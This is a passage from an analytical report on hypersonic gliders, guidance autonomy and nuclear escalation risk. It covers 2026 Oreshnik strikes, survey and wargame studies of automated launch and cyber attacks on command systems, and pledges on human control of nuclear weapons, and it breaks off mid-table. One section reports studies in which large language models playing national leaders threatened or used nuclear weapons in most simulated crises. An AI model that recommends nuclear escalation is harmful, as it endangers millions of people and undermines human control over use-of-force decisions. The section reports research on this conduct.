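Russia said it had hit an aircraft repair plant, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Claims Oreshnik Missile Struck Aircraft Repair Plant in Lviv Region* (2026). The United States did not believe that the attack on Putin's residence had happened. Early reports suggested that the warheads were again inert. *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), from the conflict-tracking group ACLED, interpreted the launch as a signal to the West.

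The May strike had a more worrying background. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that Russia had held three days of nuclear drills involving thousands of troops the week before, and had already stationed Oreshniks in Belarus. This time American and European intelligence had picked up the preparations, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine warns of possible third “Oreshnik” strike with Kyiv among likely targets*. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, thought the most likely target was a disused airport. DW reported that President Macron of France called the use of the missile "a form of escalation" and Chancellor Merz of Germany called the attack "reckless escalation". Both treated the strike as a deliberate act, and neither suggested that he had feared a nuclear attack.

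A possible accident that night received less attention. According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian monitoring channel reported a second Oreshnik and believed it had come down on Russian-held ground near Donetsk. The Ukrainian Air Force confirmed only the impact at Bila Tserkva, and OSW noted that the story soon became part of the information war. In June, *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) described a leaked Russian factory letter suggesting that a guidance fault could make the missile miss by tens of kilometres. The letter is weak evidence, and a Ukrainian newspaper has reason to publicise it. But if the fault is real, an Oreshnik aimed at the Lviv region could land in Poland without anyone deciding to attack NATO.

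Ukraine's Air Force warned of another possible Oreshnik launch on 12 June (Orlova, 2026, *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*). In September a Russian lawmaker said the hour of a fourth strike was "not far" and presented the strike as revenge for a naval drone attack on Sochi (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). A fourth strike does not seem to have followed.

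### What scholars conclude

Tracy argues that combat tends to make a new weapon seem ordinary. Before 2022, analysts and officials described hypersonic missiles as revolutionary. After the first Kinzhal strikes, President Biden called the missile consequential but said it made little difference, except that it was almost impossible to stop. After the Patriot interceptions, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency told Congress that defence was feasible. Opinion of the Oreshnik shifted faster, as people first described it as an intercontinental missile and a nuclear threat, then within days were calling it old technology in a new arrangement.

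Tracy expects this process to reduce the risk of escalation by making the weapon's owner less overconfident and its opponents less anxious. If Tracy is right, this would be good news, because what leaders believe before a launch is central to the argument about first-strike pressure. Warren's view is compatible with this, since he thinks the weapons improve Russia's ability to fight only slightly and that their current effects may be strategically unimportant.

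However, Tracy relies largely on public statements, and officials who are privately worried may still want to sound calm. He also wrote when Russia had fired only one Oreshnik. The reactions in May 2026 suggest that European leaders still did not see it as just another missile, although they could condemn a strike even if they thought the weapon unremarkable.

Familiarity could also be dangerous. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) notes that throughout the war Russia has used dual-capable long-range missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Every one has carried a conventional warhead, so an observer would reasonably expect the next one to do the same. That expectation makes a false alarm less likely, but it also makes the observer more likely to mistake a nuclear attack for a conventional one, which Acton calls a false negative. Warren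 thinks that if Russia ever used one of its novel weapons for a limited nuclear strike, the Kinzhal might be the most likely choice, partly because Russia has already used it conventionally in Ukraine.

Overconfidence in technology may have mattered most before the war began. Tracy cites Marina Favaro and Heather Williams, who attribute Russia's decision to invade partly to a false belief in its technological supremacy. If a country discovers such an error only after missiles have been used, it is too late to prevent a mistaken decision to go to war.

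### Why a war between nuclear powers would differ

Three Oreshnik launches are a small sample. If each had carried a one in ten chance of provoking a nuclear response, there would still have been about a 73% chance that none of them did. The Kinzhal and the other dual-capable missiles add many more launches, but in nearly all of these, too, the risk was limited because the target was a country without nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed country was attacked.

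Russia, a nuclear-armed country, responded to Ukraine's ATACMS and Storm Shadow attacks with a conventionally armed missile, and it did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine's drone attack on its bomber bases in 2025. This is evidence of restraint, but ATACMS and Storm Shadow carry only conventional warheads, so Russia had little reason to mistake them for nuclear weapons. Russia's three Oreshnik strikes were deliberate escalations, and Moscow announced a reason for each. The war has grown through such retaliation, and there is no public evidence that a misidentified missile contributed.

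In a direct war between Russia and NATO, an attacker would often lose too much by giving thirty minutes' notice of a strike, because the defender could use that time to move aircraft and launchers. The defender might also suspect that a message promising conventional warheads was a trick. Warren expects Russian planners to consider striking missile defences and nuclear weapons based in Europe, and he acknowledges that using conventional versions of the new missiles would create ambiguity.

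American warning has also been unusually good in this war. US satellites and radars were not attacked, though they might be in a war between nuclear powers, and intelligence agencies anticipated two of the three Oreshnik strikes. The lapse of October 2026 shows that an ally can lose US warning for a week even when no one attacks the sensors. It interrupted the warnings Washington passed to Ukraine, so it does not show how a nuclear-armed government would behave without its own warning.

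The war has not tested machine-learned guidance in a nuclear delivery system. Nothing in the public record suggests that the Kinzhal, Tsirkon or Oreshnik uses it, and Russia is not known to have fired an Avangard at Ukraine.

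## Wargames, surveys and simulated crises

Researchers use invented crises to study how a nuclear-armed government might react to a missile it misread, or to one that picked its own target, because the war in Ukraine could not show this. They put people into a crisis, change one detail, and compare what they decide. In a survey experiment, each person reads a short scenario and answers questions about it. In a wargame, players spend longer in the crisis and act as a government, alone or in a team. The decisions have no real consequences, and hardly any participants have ever had the power to launch a nuclear weapon, so these studies are better at comparing two versions of a crisis than at predicting what a president would do.

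The experiments most relevant to the debate about gliders concern launch automation. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat works better when a machine would carry it out. Other researchers have run wargames about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems and about small nuclear weapons. None of these studies varied how a missile steers, so they apply to terminal autonomy only by analogy.

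### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is the precedent for these experiments. It could give a fairly junior officer the authority to launch if a nuclear attack had cut off the Soviet leadership. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system's sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion, and the officer would have sat in a protected bunker. Some form of the system may still be active.

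Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the launch itself to a person, who could still stop a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the computer was wrong and did not pass the alarm on. Because Perimeter's sensors had to register an explosion and not just missiles in flight, an official in its bunker would have had stronger evidence than Petrov, but nobody senior to ask.

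Soviet leaders built Perimeter to ensure they could retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether a government could use a more fully automated system to get its way in a war it had started. Nuclear threats are usually hard to believe when both sides have nuclear weapons, because carrying one out would invite destruction in return. The American strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

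Other ways of giving up control, such as letting junior officers launch, still require someone to make a suicidal choice. A computer would follow its instructions regardless of the consequences, unless programmed otherwise. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected an automated threat to be more credible and more likely to make the other side back down. They acknowledge that leaders would still have to build the system, turn it on and decide whether to allow an override.

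### A Russian threat over Estonia

Their scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

Participants read one of two endings, except in one study, where they read both. In the first, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the second, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should help cross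 it.

The imagined system is far more dangerous than Perimeter. It has no official in a bunker, and it would respond to a conventional attack instead of a nuclear explosion. A radar that mistook a flock of birds for aircraft could in principle set it off.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
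| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Endings each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Was the automated threat more believable? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Were people more willing to back down? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

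Schwartz and Horowitz told people in the first survey that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They worried that this wording was too strong, because a real system might include an override, so they removed it from the later studies. The public still found the automated threat more believable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter account of the research, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give the increase as over 13 percentage points and describe a sample of more than 1,000 people, so the figure probably comes from the second survey.

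Automation had a weaker effect on what the public wanted Britain to do. In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated and 10.9% when it was not. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it under either threat, and in the second survey the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The results for members of Parliament (MPs) are odder, because on average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether or not a machine was in charge, yet they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when one was. That is a net change of ten or eleven people in a group of 117. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty if automation made no difference.

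Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs backed down from a threat they found no more believable. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with one, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for giving in to something unprecedented. The study tested neither explanation. Some MPs may also have guessed from reading both endings what the researchers were comparing, and answered accordingly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier work suggesting that this is rarely a serious problem, and having MPs read both endings let them get more information from a small group.

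### How far the results reach

The intelligence agencies in the story remove a difficulty that a real government would face, which is that a leader who claimed to have automated nuclear launch might be bluffing. A bluff could bring the benefits of the machine without the danger of building it. The leader would be unlikely to share the source code as proof, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. North Korea's announcement about its missile in October 2026 raised the same verification problem.

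Schwartz and Horowitz think that a claim of automated launch could still have some effect. Recent progress in AI makes the claim technically plausible, a leader who was losing a war might seem desperate enough to automate, and an autocrat who distrusted his generals might prefer a machine. The target would only need to think that the claim might be true. Their experiments did not test this possibility because every participant learned that the order was real.

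The study describes its effects, of 9 to 13 points, as meaningful but modest. Most participants did not change their minds. The scenario involved one aggressor and one ally, and all the participants were British. They had followed years of Russian nuclear threats that came to nothing, which may have made them harder to frighten. But those years had also shown that Russia would accept enormous losses.

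Surveys of the public matter here only if leaders pay attention to public opinion. *Atomic Responsiveness*, an experiment whose participants included sitting MPs, found that public opinion can both enable and constrain what elites want to do with nuclear weapons. A frightened public might therefore make it easier for a government to back down. But the MPs in the Estonia study differed from the public on two of the three main questions, so the public's answers may not predict the government's.

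### Firing and steering

All three studies varied who decides to fire. A glider's guidance software starts working only after that decision, so the steering-wheel argument does not apply to it. A president can decline to launch even a fully autonomous glider, or abandon a threat to use it, as easily as with an old ballistic missile. Evasive guidance might make a threat more frightening because the warhead would be more likely to arrive, but Schwartz and Horowitz measured a different effect.

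If MPs in the experiments backed down because a machine made the situation feel less predictable, they might also back down when faced with a missile said to choose its own target. Or they might decide that this detail hardly mattered once a nuclear missile was on its way. The experiments don't provide evidence for either possibility over the other.

The American analysts who want a system like Perimeter worry partly that hypersonic weapons would leave leaders too little time to respond. If governments built such systems for that reason, gliders would have increased the risk of accidental nuclear war even if their guidance worked perfectly. The Estonia study does not show whether fast missiles would push a frightened government towards automation, because its participants read about a system built to intimidate NATO. A wargame about a different technology offers some evidence on that question.

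### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. The players, most of them American, included naval officers, nuclear specialists, technologists and students. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized the region. In the second, more intense scenario, it invaded the rest of the country and readied its nuclear forces.

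The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four scenarios, which differed in whether the team had a cyber weapon that could probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had one that could do the same to the team. Each team wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions, including a nuclear attack.

The researchers wanted to test the common belief that fear starts nuclear wars. If it does, the teams whose weapons were vulnerable should have been the quickest to use them.

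| Team's situation | On nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had a cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Had a cyber weapon, also vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, every team that used them had the cyber weapon. The percentages correspond to about eight teams out of 97. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance that all eight had it would be less than 1%, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck. However, eight teams are too few to say how large the effect is.

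Vulnerable teams were mostly cautious. Many of their players said they held back because they doubted their own weapons would work. Teams with a cyber weapon were bolder. In the second scenario, more than 80% of them used it, and many combined it with air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbour's nuclear weapons. Over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. The briefing described both sides' cyber weapons in nearly the same cautious language, but players tended to trust their own and play down the neighbour's.

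This supports the part of the first-strike argument about overconfidence. A government that believed its gliders could find and destroy mobile launchers might behave like the teams that believed they could disable the neighbour's arsenal.

However, the comparison may exaggerate the danger. Players often chose the cyber weapon because they thought it was covert and less likely to cause escalation, and neither is true of a glider that blows up a missile launcher. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, so that if they found no effect, they could be more confident there was none. A glider that had to search for dozens of scattered launchers would be far less likely to disarm an opponent all at once.

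Vulnerability did lead some teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by letting lower-level commanders launch, or by automating the launch. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" as a warning to the neighbour. Another told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on the command system, so a computer failure that looked like sabotage might have started a nuclear war.

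Horowitz has argued that countries unsure of their ability to retaliate will be the most tempted by automation, and these teams behaved as he would expect. But they were worried about hackers, and had been told that they did not know how to fix their weakness. A country worried about gliders could move its missiles or put some of them to sea.

The game had no live opponent, and no team saw the results of its plan before moving on. A cabinet that launched a cyber attack, for example, never learned whether the neighbour's missiles still worked. Against a live opponent, teams might have lost some of their confidence after the first move.

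### When the game disagrees with the survey

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, did let players face each other. They also asked a similar question in a survey, which makes their work a useful check on studies that rely on surveys alone. They tested whether governments are more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have "tailored" ones, designed for particular effects such as a small explosion or a pulse that disables electronics. Supporters say these weapons make deterrence more believable, while critics fear they make nuclear war seem acceptable.

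The game is called SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands). Three people play online as fictional countries named after colours, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, players build towns, collect resources and try not to lose territory, and the highest relative score wins. Before acting, they place tokens on the map to show where they might move, and they can bluff. A large nuclear weapon permanently destroys six spaces on the map, and a small one destroys one.

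Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 games. In 209 the nuclear countries had only large weapons, and in the other 216 they also had tailored ones. The survey asked a separate group of 208 people to advise a leader as an adversary built a military base nearby, an unidentified attacker struck computer networks, and a nuclear threat followed. The percentages below are converted from Reddie and Goldblum's published regression results.

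| Measure of nuclear use | Large weapons only | Large and tailored weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: recommended it at any point | about 33% | over 60% |
| Survey: ranked it as the best option | about 9% | about 15% |
| Game: at least one use | about 73% | about 73% |
| Game: at least one use before the final round | about 61% | about 66% |

Tailored weapons nearly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use, but made almost no difference in the game. A change of eight or nine percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected in the game, but an effect as large as the survey's would have been clear.

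Part of the gap may come from how easy the survey made it to choose a nuclear option. Respondents could select as many options as they liked without facing retaliation, while players in the game had to spend resources on their moves and, except at the end, faced an opponent who might retaliate. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents who put nuclear use first, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Excluding the game's final round brought back a small difference, but this could also have been due to chance.

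Neither the survey nor the game is obviously closer to real life. The survey's respondents risked nothing, while the game's players were competing for points and used nuclear weapons in nearly three out of four games, which no nuclear-armed government does. The comparison does show that a new weapon can seem to matter a great deal in a survey and hardly at all in a game.

That is a reason to be cautious about the Estonia results, which come entirely from surveys. Automated launch might seem less persuasive to a team that had time to discuss whether Putin was bluffing, or more frightening after an hour of rising tension. The same caution would apply to a survey in which people said they feared autonomous gliders. Reddie and Goldblum mention hypersonic missiles among the subjects on which experts argue with too little data, and suggest that games like theirs could supply some.

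### Crises played by language models

Some researchers now use AI models to play the leaders. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes a study in which Kenneth Payne put three large language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, into simulated nuclear crises. The university says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Payne went further in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, saying that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games. The difference matters because a leader who threatens a strike can still decide not to launch it.

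The cause of this aggression is unclear. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) sets out three explanations. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who co-wrote the SIGNAL study, blame the models' training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect the rules of the games.

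League and Dawson had language models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The models found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side extra battlefield nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games let models write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu. They say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's games mattered, and propose a few hundred runs that would vary the goals and the menu separately.

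The results of the games with human players loosely fit their suspicion. SIGNAL set goals and kept score, and players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games. In the cyber wargame, teams wrote their own objectives, and about 9% of them used nuclear weapons even in the more intense scenario. But the two games differed in many other ways, including who played, whether they played in teams, and whether anyone could retaliate.

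This disagreement hardly matters for missile guidance. A language model in one of these games takes a description of a crisis and produces a recommendation for what a government should do. A learned steering program only turns sensor readings into steering commands. It has no information about the war and no way to recommend escalation. Even a program that picks among vehicles on the ground only classifies images and does not assess threats. Its mistakes could cause escalation, but not because it had learned an aggressive strategy.

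Language models could matter more if they advised the people who decide whether to fire. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a system trusted with such decisions would need to withstand opponents who manipulated its inputs, which has proved very hard. It also argues that nobody has data from nuclear wars to train such a system on.

### An experiment on speed, manoeuvre and autonomy

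An experiment about guidance would have to separate the effects of a glider's speed, its ability to maneuver, and the possibility that its software might one day choose targets. If people reacted more strongly to "an autonomous hypersonic missile" than to an ordinary one, researchers could not tell which of these features had alarmed them.

A related study by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed the public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to examine how far people trust a program's judgement in an identification task where AI could help. In a glider's last seconds, nobody can decide whether to trust or overrule the program, so people playing the government under attack would be more useful participants for this subject.

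Those participants could each read one of eight versions of the same crisis, covering every combination of these features:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A slow cruise missile | A fast glider |
| Manoeuvre | It holds a steady course | It changes course twice |
| Autonomy | People fixed its target before launch | Its software picks a target from a description |

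Everything else should stay the same, including the number of weapons, the uncertainty about their warheads, and their possible targets. Warning time is harder to hold constant, because a faster missile normally leaves less of it. Researchers could add a version in which the slow missile starts closer and arrives as soon as the fast one. If people feared both equally, the cause would be the short warning rather than the speed.

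Participants could see the vehicle's speed and turns on a map, as a radar operator would. They could learn about its autonomy only from an intelligence report, since it would not be visible on the track. Some participants could read that their own spies had confirmed the autonomy, and others that the enemy had only claimed it. This would also address the question about bluffing that the Estonia study did not answer.

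The description of the software must not suggest that the weapon is more accurate, since accuracy alone can cause alarm, as it did with the Pershing II. One version should give both weapons the same chance of destroying a mobile launcher, to test whether people object to autonomy itself. Another should give the autonomous weapon a higher chance, since that is the main military reason for building it.

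Researchers should ask for decisions at several points, because the arguments about autonomy make different predictions for each.

| Moment | What participants learn | What they decide | Predicted effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the crisis | The rival has fielded the weapon | Whether to disperse launchers or let commanders fire | Large if they think it can find their launchers |
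| During the glide | One weapon is approaching | Whether to wait or retaliate | Small once speed and turning are the same |
| After impact | It destroyed a nuclear launcher parked near a conventional one, and the attacker blames the software | Whether to believe the attacker, and how to respond | Uncertain, since the excuse is plausible but convenient |

A survey of about 1,000 people would have a good chance of detecting a 9-point effect from any one feature, because each person's answer helps measure all three. Testing whether autonomy alarms people only when the weapon is also fast would take about four times as many people. Detecting a 3-point effect, which might be closer to the true effect during the glide, would take around 9,000.

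The SIGNAL results suggest that researchers should then use a game, with a live opponent and a running clock, to check whichever survey result would most change how governments prepare. It makes sense to run the survey first because games are much harder to run on this scale. With 100 teams split into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only differences of nearly 30 percentage points or more in a choice that about half the teams would otherwise make.

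## Official pledges, rules and arms control proposals

Governments have said much more about who decides to fire a nuclear weapon than about what the weapon does afterwards. Their statements look similar but differ in scope, so each has to be checked for which of the four decisions it covers: whether to fire, what to hit, which route to take, and how to correct the final approach.

### Promises of human control

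In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to Su, Chernavskikh and Wan's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a SIPRI study. "Informing" extends the promise to the warning data and advice that reach a leader. "Executing" is harder to interpret, but the three countries must have meant the steps up to launch, including the planners' choice of target. Read broadly, the word could also cover steering, since a guidance program helps to carry out a launch order. But all three countries already had submarine missiles that guide themselves after launch, and none of them treated these as a breach.

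The three governments also promised that their own procedures would give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh options in a crisis. Gliders mainly reduce the time available to the other side, which no government has promised to protect.

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement covers only that decision, not the work of informing it, so software could assess the warning data and draft the options without breaching it. However, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the two leaders were explicitly discussing AI, which the 2022 paper never mentions.

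Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

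If Bessent's account is right, the new promise is much broader than the 2024 one, because choosing a target is a military decision even when the weapon is conventional. But without a written text, nobody can tell whether an officer's approval before launch would satisfy the promise, and either government could later deny having agreed to it.

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised human control over nuclear use by June 2025, according to a SIPRI count. They are the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan. Pakistan made its promise by endorsing the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a 2024 summit on military AI that repeats the wording of the 2022 American, British and French paper. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

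*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position by October 2025. The commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles did say in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", but he was describing current technology and made no commitment about the future.

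### What the promises leave undefined

None of the five states has said which actions count as critical, or what a person has to know and do to be in control. Su and colleagues found that governments use "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control" without agreed definitions. In talks on conventional weapons, Britain has said that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. Russia considers it inappropriate even to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) accepts the principle of human control but calls it insufficient because it comes with no common rules and no way to hold anyone to account.

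The definitions matter because two governments could cite the same pledge and still disagree about whether a strike was under human control. For example, a president might approve a strike on "the missile launchers in this valley" with a conventionally armed glider, whose software picks one of them when it arrives.

### Rules that reach the choice of target

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

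A glider that flies to fixed coordinates is not autonomous in this sense, however it plans its route, but one that searched for launchers might be. Under the directive, though, a homing weapon counts as only semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group" and the weapon is unlikely to find anything else when its sensor switches on. An officer could argue that the launchers in one valley are such a group. The weapon might then be exempt from the senior review, even though it could mistake a nuclear launcher for a conventional one.

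The United States holds its nuclear forces to a stricter standard of human control than its conventional weapons, including its conventional hypersonic gliders. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. The Pentagon avoids that phrase for conventional weapons because it suggests that someone supervises the weapon all the way to impact.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* began as an American text, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. The February 2023 draft included the sentence on human control from the 2022 paper, but the final November 2023 version does not mention nuclear weapons. US officials said allies wanted "much more discussion" of the subject. Su and colleagues add that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected in private, fearing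 that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

The remaining duties are general and voluntary. States should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, train the people who approve and operate these systems, and test the software throughout its life. Unlike the nuclear pledges, these duties would apply to a glider's steering program as much as to a launch system.

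### The United Nations and Geneva

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

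The resolution covers firing and the information used to decide on it. Whether it also covers targeting would depend on how a glider received its target. A radio link that officers used to send new coordinates would probably count as part of the command system. The resolution would not apply if the glider found a target with its own sensor, because nothing would pass through that system, even though people would have less control than if they sent the coordinates themselves.

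The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the opponents, abstained.

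Britain and France voted against the nuclear resolution even though it quotes their own pledge on human control, so a vote against it does not show that a country rejects human control. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it feared a step towards "a global governance regime" for the technology. The United States may have had the same worry about the nuclear resolution.

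Since 2014, states have held separate talks in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Halfway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a mandate to American and Russian opposition.

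Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Delegates settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Government experts will keep drafting the text until 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

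Deen (2026) takes the most pessimistic view in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. That seems premature, since the experts now have a deadline for producing a text. But any one state can still block the text, and two of the states most likely to do so have gliders. The treaty also concerns conventional weapons, so Russia could argue that any new rules don't cover a nuclear glider such as Avangard.

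| Text | Firing | Target | Route | Final approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes, before launch | No | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Probably | Possibly | Unclear | Unclear |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, more loosely if an operator chose the group | No | Only if the weapon selects a target |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Testing and oversight | Testing and oversight | Testing and oversight | Testing and oversight |
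| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Only through the command system | No | No |
| Geneva talks, to 2028 | Probably | Probably | Unlikely | Only if the weapon selects a target |

The gap over routes is probably harmless, because a defender cannot tell a turn that software chose from one that planners programmed before launch. The gap over targets is more serious, and it is widest for weapons that carry, or might carry, nuclear warheads.

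### What ended with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, and a glider does not follow such a path. Russia still accepted that its Avangard glider counted under the treaty, because Avangard is launched on an intercontinental missile that the treaty already covered. Russia showed the weapon to American inspectors in 2019.

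Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten most American silos. Under the cap, each would have taken one of Russia's 700 places, leaving fewer for other weapons. Russia can now add gliders without removing anything else, although it still has to pay for them.

The treaty also gave each side inspections, regular data on the other's missiles and notice of new types. Most of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspectors last visited in 2020, before the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry ended the legal right to resume these measures. Satellites can still count silos, but they cannot show whether the missile inside carries a glider. Kimball writes that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the treaty expired.

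New START never covered Dark Eagle, whose range is too short, or any Chinese or North Korean weapon. It also placed no limits on guidance software, so a renewed treaty with the same terms would help limit the number of gliders but not what their software can do in flight.

### Checking limits on software

Arms control inspectors have mostly checked things they can count or measure. Su and colleagues note that this approach works poorly for AI. A country could show inspectors one guidance program and load another after they left. Satellites could not detect the new program being copied to every missile.

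Inspectors could partly verify a missile's software with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a program and changes if anyone alters it. A country could hand over the fingerprint of its approved software, and inspectors could later check that a missile carried the same version. But they would need access to the missile's computer, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow. The fingerprint also would not show them what the program does.

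Hardware is easier to check than software. A glider cannot choose among vehicles that it cannot detect, so a rule against cameras and imaging radars in the nose would prevent it from selecting targets, whatever its software. Owners of nuclear gliders would lose little by accepting this rule, since a nuclear warhead does not have to land precisely, but owners of conventional gliders would lose much of the accuracy that makes the weapon useful. Even for nuclear gliders, inspectors would have to look inside the nose without learning how the heat shield works. In the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014, 30 countries and the European Union study how to verify compliance without exposing secrets of this kind.

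### Six proposals

| Proposal | Risk it addresses | Could others check it? | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
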